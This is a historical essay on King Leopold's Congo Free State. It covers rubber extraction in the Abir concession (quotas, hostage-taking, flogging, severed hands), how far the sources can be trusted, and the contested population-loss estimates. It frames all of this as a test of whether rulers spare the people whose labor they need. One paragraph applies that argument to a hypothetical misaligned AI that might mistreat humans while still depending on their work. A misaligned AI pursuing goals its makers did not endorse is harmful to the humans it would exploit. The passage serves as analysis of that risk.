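# The Congo Free State and the claim that rulers spare the people whose labor they need

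## Leopold's Congo and the argument from dependence

The Congo Free State (État Indépendant du Congo) covered roughly what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it personally from 1885 until Belgium annexed it in 1908. From the 1890s its income came to depend on wild rubber, which Congolese villagers gathered in the forest under threat of flogging, hostage-taking and death. The population fell steeply in these years, though historians disagree about by how much and why.

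Leopold needed the villagers' labor to get rubber, so the Congo Free State is a good test of the dependence argument. This argument holds, intuitively, that anyone who needs a population's labor will, out of self-interest, avoid harming it. Testing it requires some background on how Leopold acquired the territory, why he was always short of money there, and how rubber rescued him financially.

### How Leopold got the territory

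Leopold wanted to make Belgium a colonial power, and in the 1870s Europeans still knew little of the interior of the Congo basin. He worked through the International Association of the Congo, a private body he controlled. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley built a chain of posts for him from the coast to Stanley Pool, the widening of the river where Kinshasa now stands. Britain, France and Germany also had colonial ambitions, but they let Leopold have the Congo to avoid a conflict with one another, according to the economists Lowes and Montero in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021). Leopold presented the project as philanthropy. He promised to end the slave trade and to keep the country open to traders of every nationality, and the free-trade promise went into the Berlin Act, the treaty that closed the Berlin Conference of 1884–85.

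In April 1885 the Belgian parliament authorized the king to become head of a second state, in a union that was to be "exclusively personal". This meant that Belgium had no say in running the Free State and no duty to pay for it. Leopold held all legislative and executive power and governed by decree from Brussels.

Leopold had very little to govern with on the ground. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes 2010) describes the early Free State as a loose string of armed trading posts on the Congo River and its tributaries, dependent on existing African trade routes. Until about 1890 Leopold's officers mostly infiltrated and manipulated African trade networks and polities. After that they set out to conquer them, and they still had not finished in 1908. The army, the Force Publique, grew to about 16,000 men under 358 European officers, in a country more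 than seventy times the size of Belgium. The state ruled much of the country through local strongmen whom it recognized as chiefs, several of whom kept their own armed forces.

As promised, the Free State fought and defeated the slave-traders of the eastern Congo. But it also found cheap soldiers there. According to Roes, its army relied heavily for several years on "liberated" slaves, who were in practice prisoners of war it had enlisted.

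### A state without money

The Free State was in financial trouble from the start. In *The trouble with tariffs*, De Roo (2015) uses the surviving correspondence of Leopold's officials to estimate that the king had spent 11.5 million francs on the Congo by 1885. In 1889 Edmond van Eetvelde, Leopold's main adviser on the colony, found that customs brought in about 200,000 francs a year and the king gave another 920,000, leaving an annual deficit of some 2 million. Lowes and Montero write that by 1890 Leopold had spent almost all of his father's fortune on the Congo.

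A colony in this position would normally raise its tariffs. The Berlin Act barred the Free State from taxing imports but not exports, which it taxed from 1886. De Roo shows that the many historians who wrote that the act forbade all tariffs are mistaken. The powers lifted the ban on import duties in 1890, and the state introduced them two years later. The obstacle to higher tariffs was enforcement. French and Portuguese territory lay just across the border, and Leopold's officials believed that any tax heavier than their neighbors' would push trade across it as contraband. In 1887 they stopped taxing exports from the Upper Congo, which was nearly the whole country, and Leopold restored the tax in 1890 against their advice.

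That left borrowing, and the Belgian state lent Leopold 25 million francs to cover his deficits over ten years, on the condition that he put the colony's finances in order by 1900. If he failed, Belgium would take over. He still spent at least 2 million francs a year for some fifteen years trying to win territory on the upper Nile. Most accounts explain his pursuit of revenue by a wish for personal profit, but Roes thinks the project was essentially political, a matter of empire abroad and imperial architecture at home. This dispute makes little difference to the dependence argument, because on either view Leopold needed a great deal of money soon and meant to get it from the Congo.

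### Tires, vacant land and concessions

Pneumatic (air-filled) tires came into use around 1890, and demand for rubber rose sharply. Wild rubber grew across much of the Congo's forest. Leopold wanted to take it without sharing it with the traders to whom he had promised free access.

Leopold solved this problem by defining vacant land broadly. An ordinance of July 1, 1885 had already declared that vacant land belonged to the state. According to a U.S. State Department diplomatic paper, the state treated all land that the inhabitants did not actually occupy or cultivate as vacant, including forests where they hunted and gathered. Instructions said to date from 1886 had defined occupation more generously, to include land that people used in any way, but the government kept them unpublished for twenty years and never acted on them.

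In September 1891 Leopold issued a decree, never published in the official bulletin, that ordered the commissioners of three northern districts to secure the produce of state land, above all ivory and rubber, for the state. Circulars in 1892 forbade the inhabitants to sell such produce and traders to buy it. The trading companies protested that this broke the Berlin Act, and they had a point, because the right to trade freely meant little when the state owned nearly everything that could be traded. The governor-general, Camille Janssen, resigned. In October 1892 Leopold made a partial concession and left certain districts open to competition, but he kept about half the country.

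The half that Leopold kept was the state domain (*domaine privé*). There he granted concessions, territories where a private company had the sole right to collect rubber and other products and had powers to compel the inhabitants. In 1896 he set aside some 250,000 square kilometers as a crown domain (*domaine de la couronne*), whose revenue he controlled and spent largely on public buildings in Belgium. He temporarily closed another large area to trade, and most of it went to a company in Katanga, in the far south. Outside traders could still work in the rest, but the most valuable part, the Kasai region, stayed open only until 1902.

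The two largest rubber concessions date from 1892. The Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company, or Abir, received the basin of the Maringa and Lopori rivers for thirty years, and Anversoise received the Mongala basin for fifty. The contracts used river basins as borders because Europeans had not yet mapped most of the interior. The state took a share of the profits and, as Lowes and Montero note, Leopold was the majority stakeholder in both companies. The arrangement also saved him money, since the companies, rather than the state, had to find the men and resources to work the land.

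The state owned the forest but needed people to collect the rubber, and Leopold's lawyers proposed to obtain their labor through a tax. They reasoned that colonized people should bear the cost of their own administration and could pay in labor where there was no money. In 1892 the state set the tax at between 6 and 24 francs a year. Villagers had to pay in work because the state had just reserved for itself the rubber and ivory with which they might have earned the francs. Roes compares much of the country under this system to an enormous plantation on which Africans owed rubber to the state.

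Rubber exports rose from about 580 tons in 1895 to more than 3,700 by 1900. Lowes and Montero report that the price also rose, from 6.20 francs a kilo in 1894 to over 10 francs in 1898, while a kilo cost the concession companies roughly 1.35 francs to obtain in the Congo. State revenue grew from five and a half million francs in 1893 to about twenty-six million in 1900. The budget figures deserve some caution because the Free State published only a few budgets, which De Roo considers far from reliable, and Leopold ordered the financial records destroyed in 1906. The direction is still clear enough, and by the turn of the century the colony, which had depended on grants and loans, was running a sizeable surplus.

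### Why the regime needed the villagers

Rubber suited a ruler without capital because gathering it took almost none. A mine needs machinery, and a plantation needs years of growth before it yields anything. Congo rubber came mostly from a wild vine, *Landolphia*, that people could tap without training, and companies could ship it out by river, so they did not have to build roads. The main input was labor. Lowes and Montero argue that a concession's output depended on how many workers it had and how much rubber each brought in.

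Those workers had to be local. A rubber post had one or two Europeans, who were there to collect the rubber that others gathered. The concessions were thinly populated, and Lowes and Montero call access to labor a key constraint on production. Bringing in large numbers of outsiders would have cost money that Leopold was trying not to spend, and in 1896 the British government forbade recruiting laborers in its territories for service in the Congo.

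The state depended on the Congolese for much more than rubber. Government posts had so little funding that they lived off the surrounding area, and Roes describes regular levies of food and of porters to carry the state's goods. The army that enforced these levies was soon conscripting soldiers in the Congo as well.

So the regime depended on the Congolese about as heavily as any government has depended on anyone, but it needed their work as a group. Abir needed the men of its villages to work, but it did not need any particular man or the men's consent.

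### The argument and its four premises

Someone who knew only this much about the Free State in 1892 might well have predicted mild treatment. Labor was scarce, rubber was valuable, and only these people could gather it, so a ruler who harmed them would seem to be destroying his own source of income. This prediction needs four premises.

1. The ruler needs the people's labor.
2. Violence reduces the labor available.
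3. Those who decide on violence bear that loss, and look far enough ahead to count it.
4. Good treatment is the cheapest way to get the work.

The second premise can fail even though the dead gather no rubber, because violence can make the survivors work more. Suppose a village has a hundred men, each willing to work two days a month for what the ruler offers, so he gets 200 days. If his guards kill five of them and frighten the other ninety-five into working ten days each, he gets 950. Violence reduces the number of people who could work, but the ruler cares about the work he actually receives, which may rise for quite a while before hunger, flight and death reduce it.

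The third premise is needed because the length of that "while" matters only to someone who is still around when it ends. The premise contains two conditions. To give the man who orders a flogging a reason to hold back, the loss must fall on him, and it must do so before he leaves. A loss that comes in ten years gives him no such reason if he plans to be home in three.

The fourth premise is the most demanding. Rubber sold at 10 francs a kilo and cost 1.35 to obtain, so the companies could have paid the gatherers a good deal more and still made money. But higher pay could easily be affordable without being the cheapest option. A ruler who acts only from self-interest will pay more only if coercion would cost him even more.

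It is also easy to confuse the weak conclusion, that the ruler will not exterminate the people he needs, with the strong conclusion, that he will treat them well. The strong conclusion needs all four premises. The weak one does not need the fourth, and requires only that the ruler needs the labor, that a population that no longer exists does no work, and that somebody with the power to stop the killing notices in time. The weak conclusion is therefore compatible with a great deal of suffering. A ruler who flogs and starves people, and kills some of them, but leaves enough alive to keep the rubber coming, is not a counterexample to it.

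People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. They claim that even a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse, would not harm humans as long as it needed human workers. Here too, an AI that would not wipe humans out might still treat them badly.

The first premise held in the Free State. If self-interest still failed to protect the Congolese, at least one of the other three premises must have been false there.

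## How rubber was extracted in the Abir concession

Abir ran its concession from Basankusu, where the Maringa and Lopori rivers meet. A British consul visited the concession in 1903, and a Commission of Inquiry appointed by Leopold took evidence there in 1904. The historian Robert Harms later reconstructed how the company worked in *The World Abir Made* (1983). Abir's agents hurt villagers even though they knew they depended on them, but this knowledge affected whom they hurt and how.

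### The post, the list and the quota

When Abir opened a post in a new district, the post's one or two European agents counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and used the count to set a quota of rubber that each man owed every fortnight. Lowes and Montero, following Harms, put the quota at about 4 kilograms of dried rubber. Rubber loses much of its weight as it dries, so each man had to collect about 8 kilograms of fresh rubber, according to an earlier article by Harms that Roes quotes.

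The villagers delivered rubber on fixed market days. In *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma*, the British consul Roger Casement (1904) described a market he watched in August 1903 at Bongandanga, an Abir post on the Lopori. Armed guards marched in 242 men from a district about 30 kilometers away, each carrying his rubber. An agent weighed the rubber against a quota of 3 kilograms net, a little below Harms's figure. Men whose rubber passed cut it up and spread it out to dry while riflemen watched. Sentries held back anyone who was seriously short, to be put in the *maison des otages*, or hostage house, which was the post's prison.

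An agent showed Casement his working lists, which named the men of each village. What a man owed depended on his age and strength. Villages close to the post supplied food instead of rubber: cassava bread, bananas, fowls, and antelope or wild pig, which the older men had to hunt.

The company paid for the rubber in knives, machetes, beads and sometimes a little salt. Casement later visited three of the gatherers at home. Between them they had brought in at least 7 kilograms, worth about £2 in Europe, and had received two knives and a string of 39 glass beads. He calculated that at that rate the three would hand over £52 worth of rubber in a year for goods that cost the company about 25 shillings, roughly a fortieth as much. He bought the beads, one youth's whole pay for the fortnight, for five teaspoons of salt.

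Nobody could explain to Casement whether the rubber was a tax or a trade. Some company men told him that it was a tax, although the company booked it as its own trade. Others told him that it was ordinary commerce, but could not explain why there were guards. The legal position was also unclear. Leopold's officials had taken a decree of December 1892 to mean that they could demand labor and pass this right on to companies. George Watson Macalpine records in *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry* that the appeal court at Boma, then the capital, remarked in 1899 and again in 1903 that no existing law allowed anyone to force Africans to work. Macalpine chaired the committee of the Baptist Missionary Society, and his 1906 book condenses the Commission's official report into English. If the court was right, the tax Abir collected had no legal basis for most of the company's existence.

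### What the quota cost a village

At four kilograms a fortnight, each man owed 104 kilograms of rubber a year, and a village of 100 men owed 10.4 tons. The main burden was the time it took to find the rubber. According to Harms's figures, men from the area around Baringa, a post on the Maringa, spent about 10 days of every 14 in the forest. That is about 260 days a year for each man, or 26,000 days of labor for a village of 100 men.

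In November 1903 the Free State decreed that forced labor must not exceed 40 hours a month, or 60 eight-hour days a year. A Baringa man who worked eight hours on each of his days in the forest would have worked about 173 hours a month, more than four times the limit. Conditions at Bongandanga were easier, and Casement found that men there were away for five or six days at a time. At eight hours a day, they would still have exceeded the limit, working between 87 and 104 hours a month.

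Leopold's government saw little to change, since it had assured Britain in a note two months before the decree that the tax already took no more than 40 hours a month. The British government printed the note with Casement's report. Hardly anyone paid the tax in hours. District commissioners converted the 40 hours into a weight of rubber, and the Commission of Inquiry observed that they could set this conversion almost anywhere they liked. In February 1904 the governor-general told them that the decree had to keep increasing the state's revenue, and many confirmed the old quotas. Roes, who used circulars from the papers of one of Leopold's senior officials, concludes that the government in Brussels wanted to regularize what its agents were doing and did not intend to reform it.

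The Commission visited Abir about a year after the decree and said the rubber gatherers' situation flagrantly violated it. By then the vines near the villages had begun to run out, and a man usually had to walk for two days or more to reach good ones. He slept under an improvised shelter, without his wife or his usual food, and had to take his rubber to the post before he could go home. The commissioners found that he then had only two or three days in his village before the next trip. This fits Harms's figures well, since 10 days in the forest left four out of 14, and the walk to the post and back took one or two of those.

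A man had two or three days a fortnight, or 52 to 78 days a year, to clear land for planting, hunt, fish, and repair his house. His wife could keep up part of the farm work, unless the company had locked her up. When Casement asked the chief of a village just outside the concession why his people did not catch the fish in their river, an armed guard interrupted to say they had "no time for that".

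Much of this burden produced no rubber, because the men spent so much time walking to and from the forest. To reduce the walking, the Commission proposed that they go once every three months, stay longer, and take their wives with them. Abir could presumably have made this change without losing rubber. But the company lost nothing when gatherers wasted days, so its agents had little reason to save them time.

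### The sentries

Few men would have kept to such a timetable for a string of beads, so Abir used armed men to enforce it. Lowes and Montero report that each new post received between 25 and 80 "post sentries" with rifles. Another 65 to 100 "village sentries", who carried muzzle-loading cap guns, lived in the villages around it. The government allowed each post only 25 rifles, which had to stay on the post's grounds, so either some posts had far more than their allowance or the rules varied over time. Casement noticed elsewhere on his journey that several sentries had no license for their guns.

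The sentries were mostly outsiders, and many were former slaves. Lowes and Montero write that the companies chose strangers because they would be readier to use violence against the villagers. The head sentry in a village, the *kapita*, recruited eight to ten followers as a bodyguard and humiliated the people whom the village respected. He made the heads of lineages carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves, and he had anyone who challenged him whipped or killed. Sentries married the headmen's wives and daughters. They also took over the headmen's job of settling disputes and charged for it. Most of the able-bodied men were away in the forest, so few people were left to stand up to the sentries.

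Abir's director told the Commission that the sentries were "a necessary evil". The commissioners rejected this and recommended that the state abolish the sentries and take back their guns.

If a village resisted its sentries, Abir could send riflemen from the post, and if they failed, it could call on the state's army, the Force Publique. The army kept a large detachment at Basankusu. According to Harms, it could reach any part of the concession by river steamer within a few days. The agent at Bongandanga told Casement that people obeyed because of this army more than because of his own few guns.

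Harms found that one Abir post received 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903. Divided among 25 to 80 riflemen, that is about 220 to 700 rounds each, a large supply for guarding a warehouse. Because the figure only counts deliveries, it can't establish how many shots the sentries fired or how many people they hit.

### What happened to those who fell short

The lightest regular punishment was probably extra work. At Bongandanga, Casement saw 33 tree trunks, each weighing between half a ton and a ton, that villagers had felled and carried in for the agent's new house. The agent said he kept this job for men who were slow with their rubber.

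Men who fell well short of their rubber quota were imprisoned, usually for the fifteen days between markets, and made to work around the station. Casement counted fifteen men and youths making mats there under guard. The company held stubborn men longer or sent them further away. In one village, some thirty people gave Casement the names of men whom the company had shipped a year and a half earlier to another of its posts, about 550 kilometers away by water. Three of those men had died and only two had come back.

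Sentries and agents also flogged people with the *chicotte*, a whip of hippopotamus hide. Casement did not see this himself, but many people described it to him and said that friends had twice had to carry a man home after a flogging that year. The Commission found, in Macalpine's rendering, that hardly anyone at the Abir posts denied that the staff habitually flogged gatherers, imprisoned women and made chiefs do menial work.

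Imprisoning men had a drawback for the company, because they made mats in prison instead of gathering rubber. Taking hostages avoided this. In a village on the lower Lulongo, just downstream of the concession, Casement found a sentry of the La Lulanga company guarding fifteen women in an open shed. The sentry was holding eleven of them until their husbands brought in enough rubber. At night he tied the women together by the neck or ankle. Casement asked why he did not catch the men, since collecting rubber was their work. The sentry replied that if he locked up the men, nobody would collect it, whereas a man whose wife was a prisoner brought in his full quota quickly.

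In a way, this is what proponents of the dependence argument would expect. The sentry left the husband alone because he needed his labor, but he did not need the wife to collect rubber, so he could mistreat her. His dependence on the men gave him a reason to direct the violence at people they cared about, which spared the company the expense of persuading the men with better pay.

Abir used the same method at Bongandanga, where Casement saw it applied to food. When a village failed to supply antelope meat and blamed heavy rain, the agent apologized to his guest for the lack of meat and said he would have to send out and catch women that night. His sentries made three such seizures before morning. The agent also said that he disliked the practice but used it because supplies then came in faster. A few days later, Casement watched elderly headmen paddle off to hunt for the meat that would buy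 back their wives. One of the women had left behind a baby, who fell seriously ill without her.

Hostages often went hungry, and some starved. Somerville Gilchrist, a missionary, described a low, round hut at another Abir post, crowded with emaciated women, girls and boys. One woman told him she had given birth two days earlier and had eaten nothing. In the neighboring Anversoise concession, an employee whom the Free State had jailed for his crimes told Casement that more than 100 women and children had starved to death in his custody. He blamed his superiors, saying they had ordered the arrests and sent no food.

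Abir also often took chiefs hostage. Harms found that in July 1902 the company imprisoned 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post. It held a chief responsible for everyone's quota, whether or not he had any control over it. One chief near Bongandanga spent six weeks in prison because another man in his village had not delivered antelope meat. When the agents released him in June 1903, he was too weak to walk the three kilometers home, and he died the next morning. The Commission thought such arrests also damaged the chiefs' authority, often beyond repair. This was shortsighted even from the state's point of view, since the commissioners wanted the chiefs to collect the tax instead of the sentries.

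Shooting was the most extreme individual punishment, and sentries who shot villagers ran little risk of punishment themselves. A man with a bad thigh wound told Casement that an Abir sentry had shot him and killed his friend when villagers tried to protect their chief from arrest. A law officer investigated and had the sentry removed from the district, but the sentry was soon free and back in the area. The villager he had crippled still owed meat, and had since spent six weeks in prison for failing to hunt it. Others confirmed the story when Casement inquired further.

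If a whole village refused to deliver rubber, the army came. The officer commanding the detachment near Basankusu traveled on the company's steamers. Casement understood that he went out almost entirely to punish villages, nearly always because their rubber deliveries had fallen. Roes writes that such expeditions routinely massacred people and burned their crops and houses.

### The severed hands

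Photographs of people without hands became the best-known images of the Free State. The evidence mostly suggests that Leopold's soldiers began cutting off hands because their officers wanted them to account for their ammunition, though many readers assume it was to punish villagers who missed their quota.

The clearest description Casement found of how soldiers accounted for their cartridges was in another man's diary, which recorded a conversation with a state officer who had just come from the Momboyo River, outside the Abir concession. The officer said that whenever a corporal went out to get rubber, he received a supply of cartridges. He had to return the unused ones and bring back a right hand for each one he had used. The hand was supposed to prove that the soldier had shot a person and had not wasted the cartridge. But according to the officer, soldiers sometimes shot an animal and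 then cut a hand from a living man to account for the missing cartridge.

The same officer said that his men had used 6,000 cartridges in six months. The diarist concluded that they had killed or mutilated more than 6,000 people, one for each cartridge plus the children whom soldiers killed with their rifle butts. This estimate deserves little weight because it assumes that the soldiers never missed, never used a cartridge for hunting without covering it up, and always followed the rule. The officer's account also reached Casement through two other people, and he could not question the officer, who had died soon after the conversation.

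Lowes and Montero describe the rule as a general practice in the concessions, and add that soldiers smoked the hands to preserve them until European agents collected them. Casement's evidence is narrower, because it concerns state soldiers in one district. The mutilated people he describes meeting on the Lulongo came from villages near the La Lulanga company's headquarters, downstream of the Abir concession. La Lulanga had no legal power to police anyone, but it quartered armed guards in the villages much as Abir did.

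Over three days there, Casement saw six people whom guards had reportedly shot or mutilated. Three of them had lost a hand: two youths of about fifteen and sixteen, and a boy of about seven. Both youths also had gunshot wounds, as one would expect if the guards were accounting for shots they had fired. The older youth's relatives said the guard had announced that he would take the hand to the company's director, but they believed he had thrown it away on the road. The small boy's people, by contrast, said that a guard had knocked him down with the butt of a gun, cut off his hand, and carried it away with the hand of the village chief, whom he had shot dead. These cases are compatible with a cartridge rule at La Lulanga, but they don't prove that the company had one.

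Casement checked one of these cases in person. He went to the younger youth's village, found the guard, and had the youth accuse him to his face. One villager after another said he had seen the guard do it. The guard blamed his predecessor, who he said had cut off several hands. Casement had no doubt that the guard was guilty and asked the authorities to arrest him, which they did.

In every case Casement recorded, African soldiers or company guards cut off the hands, although on the Momboyo they were apparently meeting a demand from their European officers. Nobody knows how often this happened. Villagers seldom complained because they did not believe it would help, even in the youth's village, which was about twelve hours by canoe from a court. This suggests that there were many more cases than the authorities heard about. But the people who came to see Casement brought him the worst injuries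 they knew of, so his three days on the Lulongo are not a representative sample of the whole country. Soldiers also cut hands from corpses, and later visitors could not count those victims.

### How far to trust the sources

Casement spent only about six days in the Abir concession and visited just one of its districts. Within those limits he is a strong witness, because he saw the market, the prisoners and the captive women himself, and he usually said when he was relying on other people. He also had reason to think he had seen one of the milder posts. The agents told him that other Abir stations were run much more sternly, and he believed the agent at Bongandanga was trying to soften the system. The Free State's government disputed many of his statements in March 1904, and in July Leopold appointed the Commission of Inquiry.

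The commissioners had little reason to exaggerate the abuses. Edmond Janssens, the president, was a senior Belgian state lawyer, Baron Nisco headed the Free State's own appeal court, and the third member was a Swiss jurist named de Schumacher. The Spectator (1905), a British weekly, argued that such a body would make every possible allowance for the administration, which gave the commission's criticisms more force. The commissioners praised the Free State's railways, its courts and its suppression of the slave trade, but they confirmed most of what Casement had reported about hostages, flogging and the sentries. Their main failing, as Macalpine complained, was that their report came out without the testimony of the several hundred witnesses they had heard, so readers had only general statements.

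Macalpine tried to fill this gap by printing passages from Casement and from missionaries' letters as notes beneath the Commission's findings, so it is easy to mistake their words for the Commission's. Gilchrist's description of the hostage hut, for example, comes from a letter that the Congo Reform Association, a British campaign group, had published. Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Crime of the Congo* has a separate translation of the Commission's passage on the gatherers' time, which agrees with Macalpine's in substance.

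Scholars have mixed up the two inquiries as well. Lowes and Montero quote a villager who, as a child, saw sentries kill both his parents and cut off his mother's hands. They write that Casement collected this testimony, but they cite Janssens, which suggests that the Commission collected it.

Most of the Commission's witnesses were Congolese, and the commissioners were condescending about them. They wrote that an African told them what he wished were true, or what he thought his questioner wanted to hear. Prejudice explains some of this, but the witnesses did have a motive to exaggerate, since many believed their answers would decide whether the rubber tax continued. They also had a strong motive to keep quiet. Macalpine reports that after the hearings at Baringa, prominent witnesses were seized and deported, supposedly for being short of rubber. Several chiefs there had brought the Commission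 bundles of sticks, one for each of their people whom the sentries had killed. One chief said the total for his own village was 120 in recent years. The commissioners did not vouch for these counts and had no way to check them.

Missionaries also supplied photographs. The most famous, taken in Abir territory in 1904 by Alice Seeley Harris of the Baringa mission, shows a man named Nsala looking at the severed hand and foot of his small daughter. The picture was hard to dismiss and did much to persuade the British public. But it proves only that someone mutilated this child. We have to rely on what Nsala and the missionaries said to learn who did it and why, and photographs cannot show how common such killings were.

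The company's own records are harder to dismiss, because Abir had no reason to invent evidence against itself. Its director sent the Commission a document showing that villagers had killed or wounded 142 Abir sentries in the first seven months of 1905. The commissioners assumed that most of these attacks were reprisals and took the number as a sign of how much fighting the sentries had caused. They did not say how many villagers the company killed in return.

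## How many people died, and from what causes

Published estimates of how many people the Congo lost under Leopold run from about 3 million to more than 20 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how many people lived there when he took over in 1885. Demographers know the population of the 1950s fairly well, but that of the 1920s poorly.

### Early guesses and late counts

The best-known early population estimate comes from Stanley's river journeys. *Les sources de l'Histoire démographique du Zaïre* (Kivilu, 1974) explains how he calculated it. Stanley estimated that 806,300 people lived along the 1,513 miles of river he had explored, and assumed they occupied a strip ten miles deep on each bank. He applied the resulting density, about 27 people per square mile, to the whole country and arrived at 27 million. The English edition of his book gives 40 million because of an arithmetic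 error.

Stanley's population figure is somewhat high even on his own assumptions, since at the density he assumed, the country's actual area of about 895,000 square miles would hold 24 million people. Applying that density to the whole country is a bigger problem, because people in the Congo tended to live near rivers. If the land away from the water had been half as densely populated, the total would have been nearer 12 million.

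Other Europeans guessed lower. Camille Coquilhat, an officer who spent ten months among the Bangala people on the upper river, suggested 12 to 16 million, assuming the rest of the country was as populous as their district. The missionary George Grenfell estimated 15.5 million. Counts differed even within a single district. Coquilhat counted 137,000 people in the Bangala district, while a trader counted 100,000. Kivilu adds that explorers had reasons to estimate high, because a large population made their discoveries look important and suggested a market for European goods. He concludes that nobody can now establish how large the population was then, or even whether it was rising or falling.

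The state did little to fix this. A decree of 1891 required officials to count a village's people whenever they recognized a chief, but there were few officials, and they mostly wanted to know how many people they could tax. The colony did not begin to register people on individual cards until 1922. Even then, according to Kivilu, some administrators sent in the previous year's figures, and some hid large changes because their superiors would demand an explanation. In 1945 the cards listed 9.3 million people, but the administration believed there were 10.5 million.

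### Where the figure of 10 million comes from

The most famous estimate is by Adam Hochschild, the American journalist who wrote *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998). He thought the population fell by about half between 1880 and 1920. Officials estimated it at 10 million in 1924, so a fall by half would mean a loss of about 10 million people.

Both parts of this calculation are weak. The claim that the population had halved comes from an official Belgian body, the Commission for the Protection of the Natives, which made it in 1919 with no earlier count for comparison. Hochschild also relied on the historian Jan Vansina, who at the time thought the loss was at least half. The figure of 10 million survivors was also an estimate. Romaniuk (2013) reports in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme* that the administrative count for 1925 found only 7.7 million people. If half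 the population had died and 7.7 million were left, the loss would be 7.7 million. The calculation also covers twelve years after Leopold gave up the Congo, including the influenza pandemic of 1918.

The Congolese historian Isidore Ndaywel è Nziem first estimated the loss at 13 million and later lowered his estimate to 10 million. Since 9 or 10 million people were left in the 1920s, a loss of 13 million would require an original population of 22 or 23 million. That is close to Stanley's extrapolation but hard to derive from any other.

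### A worked back-projection

Since the early counts are so bad, demographers often start from a later one and work backward. Romaniuk directed the Congo's first national demographic survey in 1955–57. He started from the administrative count for 1952, which was 11,789,000, and trusted it because his own survey came within 1.6 percent of a similar count for 1956. He then assumed that the population had grown by an average of 1 percent a year since 1925. Over 27 years, growth at that rate multiplies a population by 1.01²⁷, or about 1.308. The population in 1925 was therefore

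11,789,000 ÷ 1.308 ≈ 9.0 million.

The result depends on the assumed growth rate. The colonial statistics office assumed 0.772 percent and got just under 9.6 million. Growth of 2 percent, the rate the survey found for the mid-1950s, would give 6.9 million, and no growth would give 11.8 million. Romaniuk's choice of 1 percent is reasonable, since sample surveys between 1928 and 1952 found an average of 0.77 percent but concentrated on districts in decline.

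Working back from the 1925 population to that of 1885 is much harder. No one has measured a growth rate for those forty years, and that rate is what is in dispute. People instead assume a population for 1885 and subtract the 1925 population from it. The table does this with several starting figures, including the 15 to 20 million that the demographer Léon de Saint Moulin proposed for about 1880. It uses Romaniuk's 9 million for 1925 throughout.

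| Assumed population in 1885 | Source of the assumption | Fall by 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 million | Stanley | 18 million (67%) |
| 20 million | Saint Moulin, high | 11 million (55%) |
| 15 million | Saint Moulin, low | 6 million (40%) |
| 12 million | Coquilhat, low | 3 million (25%) |
| 10 million | Romaniuk's high guess for 1900, carried back unchanged | 1 million (10%) |

The same evidence from the 1920s is compatible with a loss of 1 million people or 18 million. Romaniuk declines to give a figure for 1885 and admits that his 9 to 10 million for 1900 is somewhat arbitrary. The 1900 figure is also hard to reconcile with Saint Moulin's range. If both were right, the Congo would have lost at least 5 million people before 1900, when the state had barely reached much of the country and rubber exports were still rising.

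These falls in population are not death tolls, because some of the missing people were never born and others had moved across a border. But births made up for some of the deaths, so more people may have died early than the falls suggest.

More elaborate methods have the same problem. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson, in *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, used the population's distribution by age and sex to reconstruct death rates between 1937 and 1956, then projected the total population back to 1885. This makes good use of poor data, because a disaster that kills many children leaves fewer adults of that generation decades later. But the stable-population tables he used assume that birth and death rates have been steady for a long time, which was far from true in the Free State, and his reconstructed death rates begin 29 years after it ended.

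In *African Population Projections, 1850–1960*, Patrick Manning projected the population of the whole continent back from 1950. He took growth rates from India and adjusted them for local conditions, including slave trading and colonial oppression. Because he built some of the harm done by colonial rule into the calculation, his method can't measure that harm independently. His work is more helpful on undercounting. He thinks Africa had about 175 million people in 1930, a quarter more than the usual figure of 140 million. If officials in the Congo missed people at the same rate, their figure of 7.7 million for 1925 would rise to 9.6 million, close to the back-projections from 1952.

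### The case for giving no total

The Belgian historians Jean Stengers and Jean-Luc Vellut thought the data too poor to support any total. Roes calls such historians "agnostics", a fairer term than the more common "minimalists". They are right that the figure of 10 million is only one scenario. It assumes a starting population of around 19 or 20 million, which nobody has established. But not knowing the total doesn't mean it was small, and Roes warns against using this uncertainty to avoid the subject. Travelers, missionaries and Congolese witnesses described emptied districts in most parts of the country. Roes considers it certain that the population decline was severe and widespread, extending well beyond the rubber areas.

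He would rather see historians work out what happened region by region, as Vansina did in *Being Colonized* (2010) for the Kuba, a kingdom in the Kasai region. Vansina concluded that the Kuba population grew during the first two decades of Leopold's rule and then fell by about a quarter between 1900 and 1919, mainly because of disease. The timing suggests a link to the end of free trade in Kasai in 1902. But one kingdom cannot represent a country this size, and the Abir concession could still have lost half its people. Lowes and Montero cite *Being Colonized* for a national toll of 10 million, although the Kuba research had led Vansina away from his earlier view.

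### What people died of

Soldiers and sentries killed a great many people, but no one kept a usable count. State records hardly mention the victims of punitive expeditions, which officials called *promenades*, or walks. Killing was probably not the main direct cause of death, if more recent wars are a guide. Roes cites a study of the war that began in the Congo in the 1990s, in which the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, attributed only 0.4 percent of an estimated 5.4 million deaths, or about 22,000, directly to violence. Most of the others died of infectious disease, malnutrition, and conditions around pregnancy and birth.

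People went hungry partly because the rubber quota left men little time to farm, and partly because of food levies and the burning of crops. Sentries also raided livestock, and army columns with few provisions lived off whatever they found. Harvests sometimes failed for other reasons, but people who had already handed over their reserves would have had less food left when that happened.

Many people fled, which was dangerous because they left their houses and crops behind. The companies tried to stop them. Lowes and Montero, drawing on Harms, write that agents used their village lists to control movement and held chiefs responsible for the rubber owed by men who had left. Flight also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an abandoned village looks much the same whether its people are dead or hiding in the forest.

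Smallpox and sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease carried by tsetse flies, killed very large numbers of people. Both epidemics spread along the state's long transport routes and reached people already weakened by hunger and overwork, which counts against some historians' conclusion that Europeans bear little responsibility for these deaths. Roes also points out that the population fell sharply in some areas that the major epidemics missed.

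Most deaths cannot be assigned to a single cause. Suppose a man spends most of the month in the forest to meet his quota and plants too little. His family goes hungry, and his wife dies of smallpox that arrived with a column of porters. A doctor would record smallpox, but she might have been stronger without the quota and might never have caught the disease without the porters. Roes judges that forced labor made people considerably more vulnerable to famine and disease, but that nobody can measure by how much.

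### Deaths or missing births?

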